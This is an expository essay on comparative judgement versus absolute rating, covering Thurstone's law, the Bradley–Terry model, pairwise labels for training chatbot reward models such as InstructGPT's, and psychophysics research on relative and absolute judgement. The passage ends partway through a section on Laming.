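# Comparative judgement and absolute rating: the evidence on reliability and the choice of pairwise labels for reward models

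## Two ways to ask for a judgement, and the argument for comparisons

Absolute rating and comparative judgement are two ways of asking people how good something is. In an absolute rating, a judge scores one item on its own on a scale. In a comparative judgement, the judge says which of two items has more of some quality. Exam boards, survey researchers and psychologists have long used both. Chatbot developers now use both too, but most have relied on comparisons to teach their systems which answers people prefer, often arguing that people compare more reliably than they rate.

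Consider an annotator whose job is to judge chatbot answers. A user has asked for a summary of a news article about parrots, and she has two summaries in front of her. She can score each one from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), or she can say which is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, asked their annotators for both. These contractors, about 40 in all, scored the outputs for a prompt one by one on the 1–7 scale and then, on a second screen, put all of them in order from best to worst. (The parrots come from a screenshot of that interface.)

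A ranking orders three or more items and can be broken down into comparisons. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. A pairwise label is the result of one comparison, recorded as training data. Thirty-six labels from one ranking are worth less than thirty-six separate judgements, since an annotator who misreads one output can get all eight of its pairs wrong. Pairwise labels also omit how strongly one output is preferred. Scores of 7 and 2 record a wide gap and scores of 5 and 4 a narrow one, but the pairwise label is the same in both cases. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the degree of preference, and the reasons for it, among the things that comparisons and rankings leave out.

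Now let a colleague judge the same two summaries. The first annotator gives them 6 and 4, the colleague 5 and 3. They disagree about both scores and agree entirely about which summary is better. What separates them is rater severity, a judge's steady tendency to score higher or lower than other judges. Statisticians can estimate it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, do so for people and language models that rate hate speech in social media comments, using the model

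$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that a rater picks response $k$ (say, "strongly agree") and $p_{k-1}$ the probability of the response one step down. The comment's hatefulness is $\theta$, the difficulty of the survey question is $\delta$, the threshold for response $k$ is $\tau_k$, and the rater's severity is $\alpha$. Once an analyst has estimated $\alpha$, they can remove its effect from the ratings. Comparisons don't require this estimate, because a harsh judge is harsh on both items and the harshness cancels. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) explain this in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, their review of the method's use in exams. Severity is therefore a problem for raw ratings more than for adjusted ones, provided that the judges' workloads overlap enough for the analyst to tell a harsh judge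 from a poor batch.

Reliability is how far repeated judgements give the same result. If an annotator compares the same two summaries again next month, her consistency with herself is reliability within one judge. Her agreement with a colleague is reliability between judges. A severe judge may repeat her own scores perfectly and still differ from everyone else, so the first kind of reliability does not guarantee the second. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. They call these rates quite high. Choosing at random between two options would give about 50%.

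Reliable judgements may still lack validity, which is how far a judgement measures the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose that neither annotator has time to read the parrot article. Both prefer the smoother summary, which contains an invented finding, and both would prefer it again next month. Their judgements would be perfectly reliable but wrong. Kelly and colleagues describe a similar case, a study by McMahon and Jones in which students and teachers separately compared pupils' reports of a chemistry experiment. The students put factual recall first and the teachers put scientific explanation first. Both groups produced highly reliable scales, with coefficients of .893 for the students and .874 for the teachers, so an examiner could not have chosen between the scales on reliability alone.

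The InstructGPT labels have a milder form of the same problem. Annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. For the final evaluations, the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what Ouyang and colleagues said "we really care about".

### Where the labels go

Developers need such judgements because nobody can write a formula for many of the qualities they want. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots in February 2025 from the same prompt, and asks which is better. A person can answer that, but not for the enormous number of outputs that a chatbot produces in training, so a reward model judges those instead. It learns from human judgements to score outputs, and another model then learns to produce outputs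 that score higher.

InstructGPT's training had three steps. First, annotators wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained a language model to imitate them. Annotators then ranked outputs from the resulting models, and the developers trained a reward model on the pairs in those rankings. Finally, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning procedure adjusted the language model to raise its scores. No human judgement enters the reward after the second step, so the language model learns any errors in the pairwise labels.

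The reward model is a language model whose last layer, which would otherwise predict the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number. In training, it scores each of two answers separately, along with the prompt. If the answer the annotator preferred scores lower, or only a little higher, the training procedure changes the model's weights to raise that answer's score relative to the other's. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the most common type, which uses the Bradley–Terry model, where the log-odds of one item beating another equal the difference between their scale values.

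Although developers train a reward model on comparisons, the finished model is in effect an absolute rater, since it takes one answer and gives it one score. But the scores have no natural zero, because adding a hundred to all of them would leave every predicted preference unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading such a score as an absolute measurement for this reason.

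Reward models can also be trained on judgements of single items. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe work in which people judged single actions as good or bad, and researchers converted these judgements to numbers and fitted a reward model to them by regression. Developers could do the same with scores from 1 to 7, but most chose comparisons instead, and that choice needs justification.

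### The argument in five premises

The most common argument for comparisons is that people find it easier to compare things than to score them one at a time. *Comparative Judgement*, by the English exam board AQA, gives the example of someone ordering ten biscuits by tastiness, who will try one, compare a second with it, and fit each new biscuit in among the others. Writers on machine learning make the same claim about annotators. Comparisons are "often easier and more reliable than scalar reward assignment", according to *From Approximation to Emergence*. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a judge who sees one item alone has nothing to anchor her score to, which makes it hard to be consistent, and that comparisons are less biased and subjective. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says only that comparisons are widely used because people are assumed to find them easier.

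How good is the evidence? In educational research, Kelly and colleagues found confident statements that psychology had established the point, and behind them few citations beyond the work of two psychologists, Louis Thurstone and Donald Laming. They do not conclude that the claim is false. Supporting evidence probably exists in other fields, they say, but nobody has brought it together. Part of the difficulty is that "people compare better than they rate" runs several claims into one. As a case for training reward models on pairwise labels, it needs five premises:

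1. A single comparison contains less error than a single rating.
2. Lower error gives better estimates for the same effort.
3. The comparison measures the same quality as the rating, and that quality is the one wanted.
4. All this holds for the outputs of language models and yields better reward models.
5. The builders of reward models chose comparisons because of this evidence.

The cancelling of severity gives premise 1 some support, but less than it seems to. A judge's score for an item can be written as $q + s + e$, where $q$ is the item's quality, $s$ is her severity and $e$ is a chance error. Subtracting her score for one item from her score for another removes $s$ but leaves two chance errors. If those errors are independent and equally large, the error in the difference has twice the variance of the error in a single rating. Direct comparison improves on subtracting separate ratings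 only if seeing the items together makes the errors smaller or makes them partly cancel. The algebra can't show whether it does, because that depends on human perception.

Even a very accurate comparison may yield little information for the effort it takes, so premise 2 needs its own argument. The annotator has to read both summaries to compare them, and after the same reading she could have scored each on a seven-point scale instead of answering one question with two possible answers. Kaufmann and colleagues, who favour comparisons on the whole, concede that each label conveys relatively little information. The high reliabilities that exam researchers report do not settle the matter either, because almost any method would benefit from more readings of each script. Kelly and colleagues note that judges in those exercises see each script several times, whereas a response in conventional marking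 is likely to get one or two readings.

Premise 3 is about validity, and there is already some reason to doubt it. In an experiment in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7 one at a time, and in another condition scored both answers in a pair on the same scale. The orders implied by the two sets of scores were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers suggest that annotators attend to different qualities when they can see a second answer. That is a conjecture, and chance error must explain part of the inconsistency, but the conditions differed only in whether annotators saw the answers singly or in pairs. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, warns that a bias towards longer answers is more likely to appear in comparisons than in ratings. If every judge has that bias, they will agree more often but their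 judgements will be less valid.

Defenders of comparative judgement accept that validity needs testing. In *The validity of comparative judgement*, Jones and Inglis (2023) reply to Kelly and colleagues by listing the tests their own group has run. Some check whether scores from comparisons agree with another measure of the same quality (convergent validity) and differ from a measure of something else (divergent validity). In secondary-school mathematics, pupils' numeracy predicted their scores and their written communication did not. In primary schools both did, so the judges may have been rewarding good prose along with good mathematics. Other tests examine the content of the task and the grounds for the judgements (content validity), for instance by having 94 mathematics teachers review an exam. These results apply to the subjects and judges tested, so a developer cannot assume they hold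 for chatbots.

Premise 4 asserts this transfer. Kelly and colleagues point out that Thurstone, who worked out the statistics of comparative judgement in the 1920s, applied them to things a judge can take in almost at a glance, such as short statements and handwriting samples. Someone comparing two long chatbot answers has to remember the first while reading the second. Better labels also do not necessarily produce a better reward model. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The reward models predicted 69.6% of that group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. This is a useful check on whether a reward model generalises to new annotators, but it tests the model against more labels of the same kind. If the labels favour smoothness over truth,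 a reward model that predicts them well will also favour smoothness.

Premises 1 to 4, if true, would justify using comparisons. Premise 5 is about why people adopted them, and it could be false even if the other four are true. A developer who copied the method from an earlier paper, without reading any of the psychology research, may still have copied a good method. A developer could also read the evidence carefully and be misled, if it was weak or came from a different task, such as judging handwriting.

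### What "convenience" could mean

If developers did not choose comparisons because of the evidence, the natural alternative is that they found them convenient. "Convenient" can mean at least three things, and each affects the argument differently.

It can mean ease for the annotator, who does not have to decide what separates a 5 from a 6. This kind of ease can help justify using comparisons, because if they take less time, the same budget buys more labels, and premise 2 is partly about that. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine outputs at once to collect comparisons faster. But a judgement that is quick and pleasant to make can still be inaccurate.

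Comparisons are also convenient statistically. The Bradley–Terry model gives a tractable likelihood, a formula for the probability of the recorded choices that a computer can easily maximise, and Lambert writes the resulting training objective in one line of code. The developer also does not need to reconcile the different ways 40 annotators use a rating scale. These advantages can hardly be the whole reason for choosing comparisons, since regression on ratings is not difficult either.

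The last sense is inherited method, where people use comparisons because the previous paper did. Ouyang and colleagues say their methodology follows two earlier OpenAI papers on text, and they trace the technique back to earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. An inherited method may be sound, but the reasons for it have to be found in the work that first used it. This technique began with simulated robots and Atari games, where annotators judged an agent's behaviour rather than text.

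## How comparisons become a scale

Pairwise labels record only wins and losses, but a reward model has to output a number. Suppose annotators compare three summaries of the parrot article. Summary A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B beats C in 6 of 10. Statisticians can turn these results into scores because the choices were not unanimous. If A had won all ten comparisons, the results would have shown that A was better, but not by how much. B's two wins against A suggest a moderate gap between them, and C's four wins against B suggest a smaller one.

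### Thurstone's law

Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the inconsistency of people's judgements. Someone asked on several occasions which of two handwriting samples is better will sometimes change her answer. Thurstone concluded that a sample looks a little better on some occasions and a little worse on others, and that its place on the scale is the impression it makes most often. In any one comparison, the judge picks the sample that looks better at that moment. The worse sample will therefore be picked fairly often when the two are close on the scale, and hardly ever when they are far apart.

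The full law is

$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scale values of the two items, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the impressions they make, and $r$ is the correlation between those impressions within a single comparison. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and it is the unit of the scale. The remaining term, $x_{AB}$, is A's win rate converted into a number of those units. It is the point on a standard normal distribution with that share of the distribution below it, so a win rate of 50% gives 0 and a win rate of 84% gives about 1.

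For a single observer, Thurstone defined the scale as whatever spacing of the items makes the observer's impressions normally distributed, so normality is not an assumption. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct". The definition still has a testable consequence, because the spacing must be the same whichever item's impressions define it. When a group of judges each see a pair once, normality is an assumption, which Thurstone thought was safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. Annotators who disagree about whether a summary should be short or complete may be such a group.

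The full law has too many unknowns to solve, since every new pair brings its own correlation. Thurstone therefore described five cases, each simpler than the last. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all items have the same spread and that the two impressions in a comparison are uncorrelated. The square root is then the same for every pair, and can serve as the unit:

$$S_A - S_B = \Phi^{-1}(p_{AB})$$

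where $p_{AB}$ is the share of comparisons that A wins and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the conversion from win rates to standard deviations. This is the version that Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, use in their tutorial. Thurstone took the spread of a single item as his unit instead, which makes every gap about 1.41 times as large and changes nothing else.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. Thurstone warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test, and recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling". Yet he seems to have used it more than any other case, according to *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007), a review written for studies of exam standards. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three handwriting specimens in which each better one also makes a more variable impression. B beats A 71% of the time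 and C beats B just as often, but one gap is 1.5 times the size of the other. Case V would make the two gaps equal. The same problem probably affects chatbot answers, since a long, uneven answer probably makes a more variable impression than a one-line answer.

Thurstone described two opposing effects on the correlation $r$. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both items, which makes $r$ positive. Contrast between the items makes $r$ negative, just as a tall person looks taller beside a short one.

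The value of $r$ matters for premise 1, the claim that a single comparison contains less error than a single rating. With equal spreads, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. At $r = 0$ this is $2\sigma^2$, the same as the error from subtracting two separate ratings, if a rating simply reports an impression. At $r = 0.5$ it falls to $\sigma^2$. Case V with $r = 0$ therefore gives comparisons no advantage in accuracy over separate ratings. Researchers can't tell from win rates alone whether such an advantage exists because, as Tsukida and Gupta note, Case V works just as well when the correlations are equal as when they are zero. In both cases the spread of the differences is the same for every pair, and that spread is the unit of the scale. To find out whether seeing two items together reduces error, researchers have to measure the error against something outside the scale.

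### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_A - S_B)}}$$

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the many arguments that lead to the same formula. It adds a proof that, under plausible constraints, the model is the simplest one for paired-comparison data on an explicit measure of simplicity. Exam researchers adopted the model for more practical reasons. Bramley describes the logistic function as more tractable than the normal one, and Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, suggest that the model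 spread in education because it has the same form as the Rasch models already used there for test questions.

Case V and Bradley–Terry give nearly the same result for the three summaries. In Case V, A's 80% win rate over B gives a gap of 0.84, and B's 60% win rate over C gives a gap of 0.25. These add up to a gap of 1.09 between A and C, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 86% for A. In Bradley–Terry, log-odds add, so odds multiply. A's odds against B are 4 to 1 and B's odds against C are 1.5 to 1, so A's odds against C are 6 to 1, which is also an expected win rate of about 86%.

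The two models' predictions diverge when one item nearly always beats the other. If A beat B 95% of the time and B beat C 95% of the time, Case V predicts that A would lose to C about once in 2,000 comparisons, and Bradley–Terry predicts about once in 360. Annotators would have to compare A with C thousands of times to show which prediction was right.

Now suppose annotators also compare A with C, and A wins only 7 times out of 10. No set of scale values fits all three results exactly. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the recorded choices most probable. In the Bradley–Terry model, those values reproduce each item's total number of wins: 15 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C. The fitted win rates are 74% for A over B, 54% for B over C and 76% for A over C, each about six percentage points from the observed rates. With ten comparisons per pair, chance alone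 could easily produce differences of that size.

### What the scale gains and loses

Bradley–Terry makes it easy to see why a judge's severity cancels. Let a harsh judge mark every item down by $s$. Her log-odds of choosing A over B are then

$$(S_A - s) - (S_B - s) = S_A - S_B$$

which are the same as anyone else's. Cambridge Assessment, an exam body, credits this result to David Andrich (1978).

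Severity cancels only if it is constant. A judge who marks down only long answers subtracts $s$ from just one side of the equation when comparing a long answer with a short one. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, therefore describe judges' biases as unimportant provided that the judges can perceive differences in quality on shared criteria. A dislike of long answers adds noise if one annotator has it, but moves long answers down the scale if most annotators do.

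Comparisons also remove the need to define the points of a scale. Tsukida and Gupta ask how bad an image has to be to score 1 out of 10, and what a judge should do with an image that seems to deserve 15. A judge who only has to choose the better of two images can ignore both questions. The judge still has to know what "better" means, and an annotator who is unsure whether accuracy outweighs fluency will be unsure whether rating or comparing.

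Cancelling the judges' severity also leaves the scale without a fixed zero point. Win rates can't distinguish three harsh judges from three poor summaries, because the subtraction that removes severity also removes any level of quality the summaries share. Tsukida and Gupta compare the resulting scale to Celsius and Fahrenheit, where differences are meaningful but zero is set by convention. Statisticians set the zero by fixing one item at zero or by making all the values sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends the second method because it gives the estimated scores the smallest total variance. Neither method shows whether any item is good enough. A could beat B 80% of the time even if A, B and C all contained invented findings.

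Exam boards have to decide who passes, and comparisons alone don't set a pass mark. *Using pairwise comparison and ordered exemplars* (Humphry, 2023) describes a two-stage method in which judges first compare students' performances and a separate procedure then sets the standard. The scale's unit also causes problems. Bramley reviews studies that used comparisons to check whether different boards' exams were equally demanding. The studies could detect that one board's scripts were lower on the scale than another's, but their designs did not connect the scale to the original marks, so nobody could tell whether the difference was large enough to justify moving a grade boundary.

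A single scale also requires choices that are consistent with one another. In both models, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates, which is 80% for the three summaries. Rock–paper–scissors breaks this rule, and Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce it. A pool of annotators can break it even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of them rank the summaries A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three summaries the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Some loss of this kind is inevitable, because ten items have 45 pairwise win rates and the model has only nine free numbers to describe them.

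Annotators need not compare every pair, since A and C can be placed on the scale through their results against B. But if one group of summaries is never compared with another, directly or through a chain of other items, the data do not determine the distance between the groups. Hamilton and Tawn explain that maximum likelihood also gives no finite value to items that win or lose every comparison, because moving a perfect winner further up always makes its record a little more probable. Exam software handles this with small corrections, and one common correction treats 20 wins out of 20 as 19.7. No More Marking, a comparative judgement platform, asks schools for 20 comparisons per script, while *Comparing the simplified pairs method*, a Cambridge Assessment study, cites research that puts the likely minimum at about ten. Exam researchers summarise how precisely the comparisons have placed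 the scripts in a coefficient called scale separation reliability.

### From a value for each item to a neural network

Training a reward model means fitting the same Bradley–Terry model by the same principle. Write $g(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the logistic function. The probability of one recorded choice is then $g(S_{\text{winner}} - S_{\text{loser}})$. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and making that product as large as possible is equivalent to making the average of the negative logarithms as small as possible. A reward model puts a neural network's score $r_\theta(x, y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$, in place of the separate value $S$. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is therefore

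$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log g\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the response that the annotator preferred, $y_i^{-}$ is the one she rejected, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same derivation. If the network puts the preferred summary 1.79 above the other, which amounts to odds of 6 to 1, the loss on that pair is 0.15. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the network has the two summaries the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 1.95, and the training procedure pushes the scores six times as hard as it does when the order is right.

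The derivation assumed that choices are independent. Labels taken from a single ranking violate that assumption, and so do labels from an annotator who remembers an output from an earlier pair. Bramley raises the same problem of memory for examiners, who are likely to recognise scripts they have already read.

Under the classical model, an item's value depends on its own results and on those of the items connected to it. In a reward model, every comparison adjusts the same network weights, so a label on a summary about parrots also affects the score of a summary about penguins. This lets the model score responses that no annotator has seen, as Fang and colleagues explain.

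However, the zero point becomes more arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that when annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Each prompt therefore has its own zero. If a reward model gives 3 to a summary about parrots and 1 to a poem about goldfish, the difference comes from how the network happens to generalise, not from any annotator's choice.

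*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) examines whether this use of the model is legitimate. It contrasts reward modelling with public "arenas", where people compare chatbots' answers and the Bradley–Terry model ranks the chatbots. One arena had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling the items are individual responses, and a typical response appears in exactly one comparison, so $N$ responses come with only $N/2$ comparisons. The number needed to estimate $N$ separate values grows at least as fast as $N \log N$, so a larger dataset of the same design would still have too few.

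Separate values would be useless here because a response that appears in only one comparison has either won or lost it, and maximum likelihood would send its value to plus or minus infinity. InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine outputs gave each output more comparisons, but the top output still won all its pairs and the bottom one lost all of them. Reward modelling therefore depends on the network's ability to generalise from one response to another. Sun and colleagues compare this to how sports analysts rate a new team before its first match, using facts such as its players and finances.

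They also prove that, given enough comparisons, a neural network trained with this loss recovers the true rewards up to an additive constant. The theorem applies to a simple network that works from fixed numerical summaries of the text, and it assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with those summaries. It also assumes that every response has a fixed true reward, and that differences between annotators' biases follow the same logistic distribution for every pair. Sun and colleagues remark that the earlier papers on reward modelling, including the one on InstructGPT, had not stated such assumptions. The proof shows that the network will find a latent scale if there is one, but not that annotators' choices fit a single scale.

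They also argue that nobody needs the Bradley–Terry model in particular. A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers needs it to put them in the right order, but the exact probabilities don't matter. One alternative is to break up the pairs and train an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single response, whether it won or lost. The version published at the ICLR conference, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), tested the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, using each reward model to choose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers did better overall, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that. If annotators err independently about a common truth, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators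 implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time.

However, the labels in these runs came from an existing reward model rather than from people. The researchers took its scores as the true ones and added errors according to a logistic formula, so the labels followed a Bradley–Terry model by construction. The runs therefore cannot show how either method performs when annotators' preferences are circular. The same limitation applies to their finding that reward models improved when the labels compared responses to different prompts. Such labels would connect the separate zeros, and a reward model can supply them easily because it scores each response by itself, whereas a person would have to decide whether a summary about parrots is better as a summary than a poem about a goldfish is as a poem.

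## What psychophysics shows about relative and absolute judgement

Premise 1, the claim that a single comparison contains less error than a single rating, is easiest to test in psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to what people perceive. Instruments can measure tones, weights and lights independently of anyone's judgement, so an experimenter knows the right answer and can count people's mistakes. Win rates alone lack this independent check, so they cannot show whether people judge two items more accurately together than one at a time.

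Psychophysicists use three tasks that are easy to confuse. In discrimination, a listener hears two tones and says which is higher or louder. In absolute identification, the experimenter numbers a set of tones in order, plays one and asks for its number, so every answer is right or wrong. In rating, the listener says how loud a tone seems, and there is no correct number. An annotator who scores a summary from 1 to 7 is rating, but the best-known evidence on the limits of absolute judgement comes from identification.

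### Telling tones apart and naming them

Miller brought that evidence together in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). His first example is an experiment by Pollack, who asked listeners to identify tones by assigned numbers and told them the correct answer after each response. The tones ranged from 100 to 8,000 Hz, spaced in equal ratios. Listeners never confused the tones when there were only two or three, and rarely did when there were four. They often confused them when there were five or more, and made many mistakes with fourteen.

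Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, so naming one of eight equally likely tones correctly conveys three bits. A listener who can only narrow each tone down to two neighbours conveys two bits. Naming each of Pollack's fourteen tones correctly would have conveyed 3.8 bits, but however many tones he used, his listeners never conveyed more than about 2.5 bits, the equivalent of identifying about six tones perfectly.

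Changing the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 made little difference to this limit. Someone who can identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another will still make mistakes when all ten come in a single series. The limits for other senses are similar, at 2.3 bits each for loudness and brightness and 1.9 for the saltiness of water. Judgements of a pointer's position on a line gave the highest figures, between 3.2 and 3.9 bits. The average across all the single qualities Miller reviewed was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories. Musicians with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 pitches, an exception he admitted he could not explain.

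The same listeners can tell far more tones apart in pairs. Pollack's range covers a little over six octaves, or about 76 semitones, and most people can hear that two neighbouring notes on a piano are different. Miller named relative judgement as the first way round the limit on identification, but did not review the evidence for it. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes two relevant experiments. In one, people identified two neighbouring stimuli almost perfectly when these were the only two in the set, but did much worse when the same two were part of a larger set. In the other, listeners identified tones whose frequencies were 3.7%, 5% or 7.6% apart. The widest gap is larger than a semitone, yet the listeners did hardly any better with it than with the narrowest, so their mistakes had little to do with how well they could tell neighbouring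 tones apart.

Ratings are also unreliable. Stewart and colleagues report that people's estimates of a stimulus's magnitude are typically about a hundred times as variable as their threshold discriminations of the same stimuli. Premise 1 therefore holds by a wide margin for simple sensations.

Premise 2, that lower error gives better estimates for the same effort, does not follow. A comparison has two possible answers and so conveys at most one bit, whereas Pollack's listeners conveyed about 2.5 bits each time they named a tone. Sorting tones into six classes by comparing them with reference tones would take two or three comparisons per tone. Comparisons are most useful when the items are close. If two tones are a semitone apart, it is hard to tell from their separately guessed numbers which is higher, and one comparison will probably settle it. If they are three octaves apart, the result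 of a comparison is predictable, and the two numbers would give both the order and a rough idea of the distance.

### Naming a tone by the one before it

Why can people hear a difference that they cannot use to name a tone? Most theories of identification assume that listeners compare each tone with a long-term memory of the set. Stewart and colleagues propose instead that listeners compare it with the previous tone. Suppose there are ten tones, and a listener has just learned that the last one was number 4. The next sounds four steps higher, so she answers 8. In their model, her answer is

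$$R_n = F_{n-1} + \frac{D}{\lambda} + \rho Z$$

where $F_{n-1}$ is the correct number of the previous tone, $D$ is the difference she hears between the two tones, and $\lambda$ is the difference that she takes to equal one step. $Z$ is a random error with the same spread on every trial. It is multiplied by $\rho$, the number of answers still open to her. She is almost always right about whether a tone is higher or lower than the last (in one of their experiments, only 1.2% of answers went in the wrong direction), so after a 4 a higher tone leaves her six possible answers, 5 to 10. After a 6 it would leave four, and her answer would vary less.

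Spacing the tones more widely does not remove the error, because it arises when the listener turns a difference into a number. This bears on premise 1. Thurstone's Case V gives comparisons no advantage in accuracy, but that assumes a rating simply reports an impression. On Stewart and colleagues' account, choosing the number adds another error, which someone who only says "higher" or "lower" mostly avoids.

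The model also explains why answers depend on what came before. People's answers are pulled towards the previous stimulus, which psychologists call assimilation, and pushed away from stimuli further back, which they call contrast. Stewart and colleagues derive both effects from one assumption, that some of the last difference a listener heard gets mixed into the current one. Take the tones 7, 4 and 8. The current difference is +4 and the one before it was −3. If a fifth of the earlier difference gets mixed in, the listener hears 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 and her answer averages 7.4 instead of 8. More generally, her average error is

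$$0.2 \times (\text{previous tone} - \text{tone before that})$$

so a higher previous tone raises her answer and a higher tone before that lowers it. The share of one fifth is only an illustration, but the values fitted to real experiments ran from 0.07 to 0.31.

An experiment by Stewart and Chater supports the idea that listeners rely on the previous sound. They played sounds at eight loudness levels, choosing a pure tone or a hiss at random each time. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, and listeners were less accurate. They should have been more accurate if they judged each sound absolutely and the previous one only biased them.

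Other psychologists dispute the model. *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) grants that it predicts most of the classic results about which answers people choose, but objects that it does not predict response times. The critics also found that people are more accurate after a large jump between stimuli, and argued that the model could fit this result only by no longer fitting others. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict greater accuracy after large jumps when fitted to data from individual trials, although it underestimates the effect. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two experiments as evidence against any role for relative judgement in the task.

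People clearly retain some memory of absolute magnitudes. When researchers changed the loudness of a whole set of tones from one day to the next, listeners' answers were biased towards the numbers they had used the day before. Stewart and Matthews, in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, also accept that identifying unevenly spaced stimuli requires long-term knowledge of the categories, though they argue that this knowledge need not link each magnitude directly to a label. The two sides disagree about how people identify tones, but both accept that people do it badly.

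### The same item in a different set

Ratings depend on the rest of the set as well as on the last item. In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci explained this as a compromise between two habits. A rater who followed only the first, the range principle, would divide the distance between the lowest and highest items into equal parts and give each part one category. A rater who followed only the second, the frequency principle, would use every category equally often. In Parducci's range–frequency theory, the judgement of an item is a weighted average of the two:

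$$J = wR + (1-w)F$$

$R$ is the item's position between the two extremes, $F$ is its position in the rank order, and both run from 0 to 1. In experiments, the weight $w$ is usually about one half.

Suppose that summaries have a true quality between 0 and 100, and that an annotator rates a summary of quality 50 along with five others. In one batch the six qualities are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90. In another they are 10, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The summary of quality 50 is halfway between the extremes in both batches, so $R$ is 0.5 in each. But it ranks fifth from the bottom in the first batch, which makes $F$ 0.8, and second from the bottom in the other, which makes $F$ 0.2. With $w$ at one half, $J$ is 0.65 in the first batch and 0.35 in the second, or 4.9 and 3.1 when stretched over a scale from 1 to 7. If the annotator had never seen the summary of quality 90, the summary of quality 50 would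 have been the best in the first batch and scored 7.

Correcting for rater severity would not solve this problem, because the same annotator can be generous to a summary in one batch and harsh to it in the next. Comparisons avoid the problem, at least in theory. Both $R$ and $F$ rise with quality, so the context changes the spacing between the ratings in a batch but not their order. A developer who collects ratings can also reduce the problem by giving each annotator a large random sample of summaries, which makes the contexts similar across batches.

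Raters can also judge an item against others they were never shown. In a gambling experiment that Parducci helped run, players could win up to $200 but never lost more than $100. If they had judged outcomes only against the ones they saw, the largest loss should have received the lowest possible rating. They rated it only moderately dissatisfying, as if they were comparing it with a $200 loss that never happened.

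### Laming's claim that all judgement is comparison

Exam researchers cite the psychologist Donald Laming on this subject more often than anyone except Thurstone. He concluded from such findings, in a 2004 book, that "There is no absolute judgment. All judgments are comparisons of one thing with another." In his 1984 model of identification, people can judge only whether a stimulus is much less than, less than, equal to, more than or much more than the one before. Five equally likely answers carry 2.3 bits, the same figure Miller reported for loudness.

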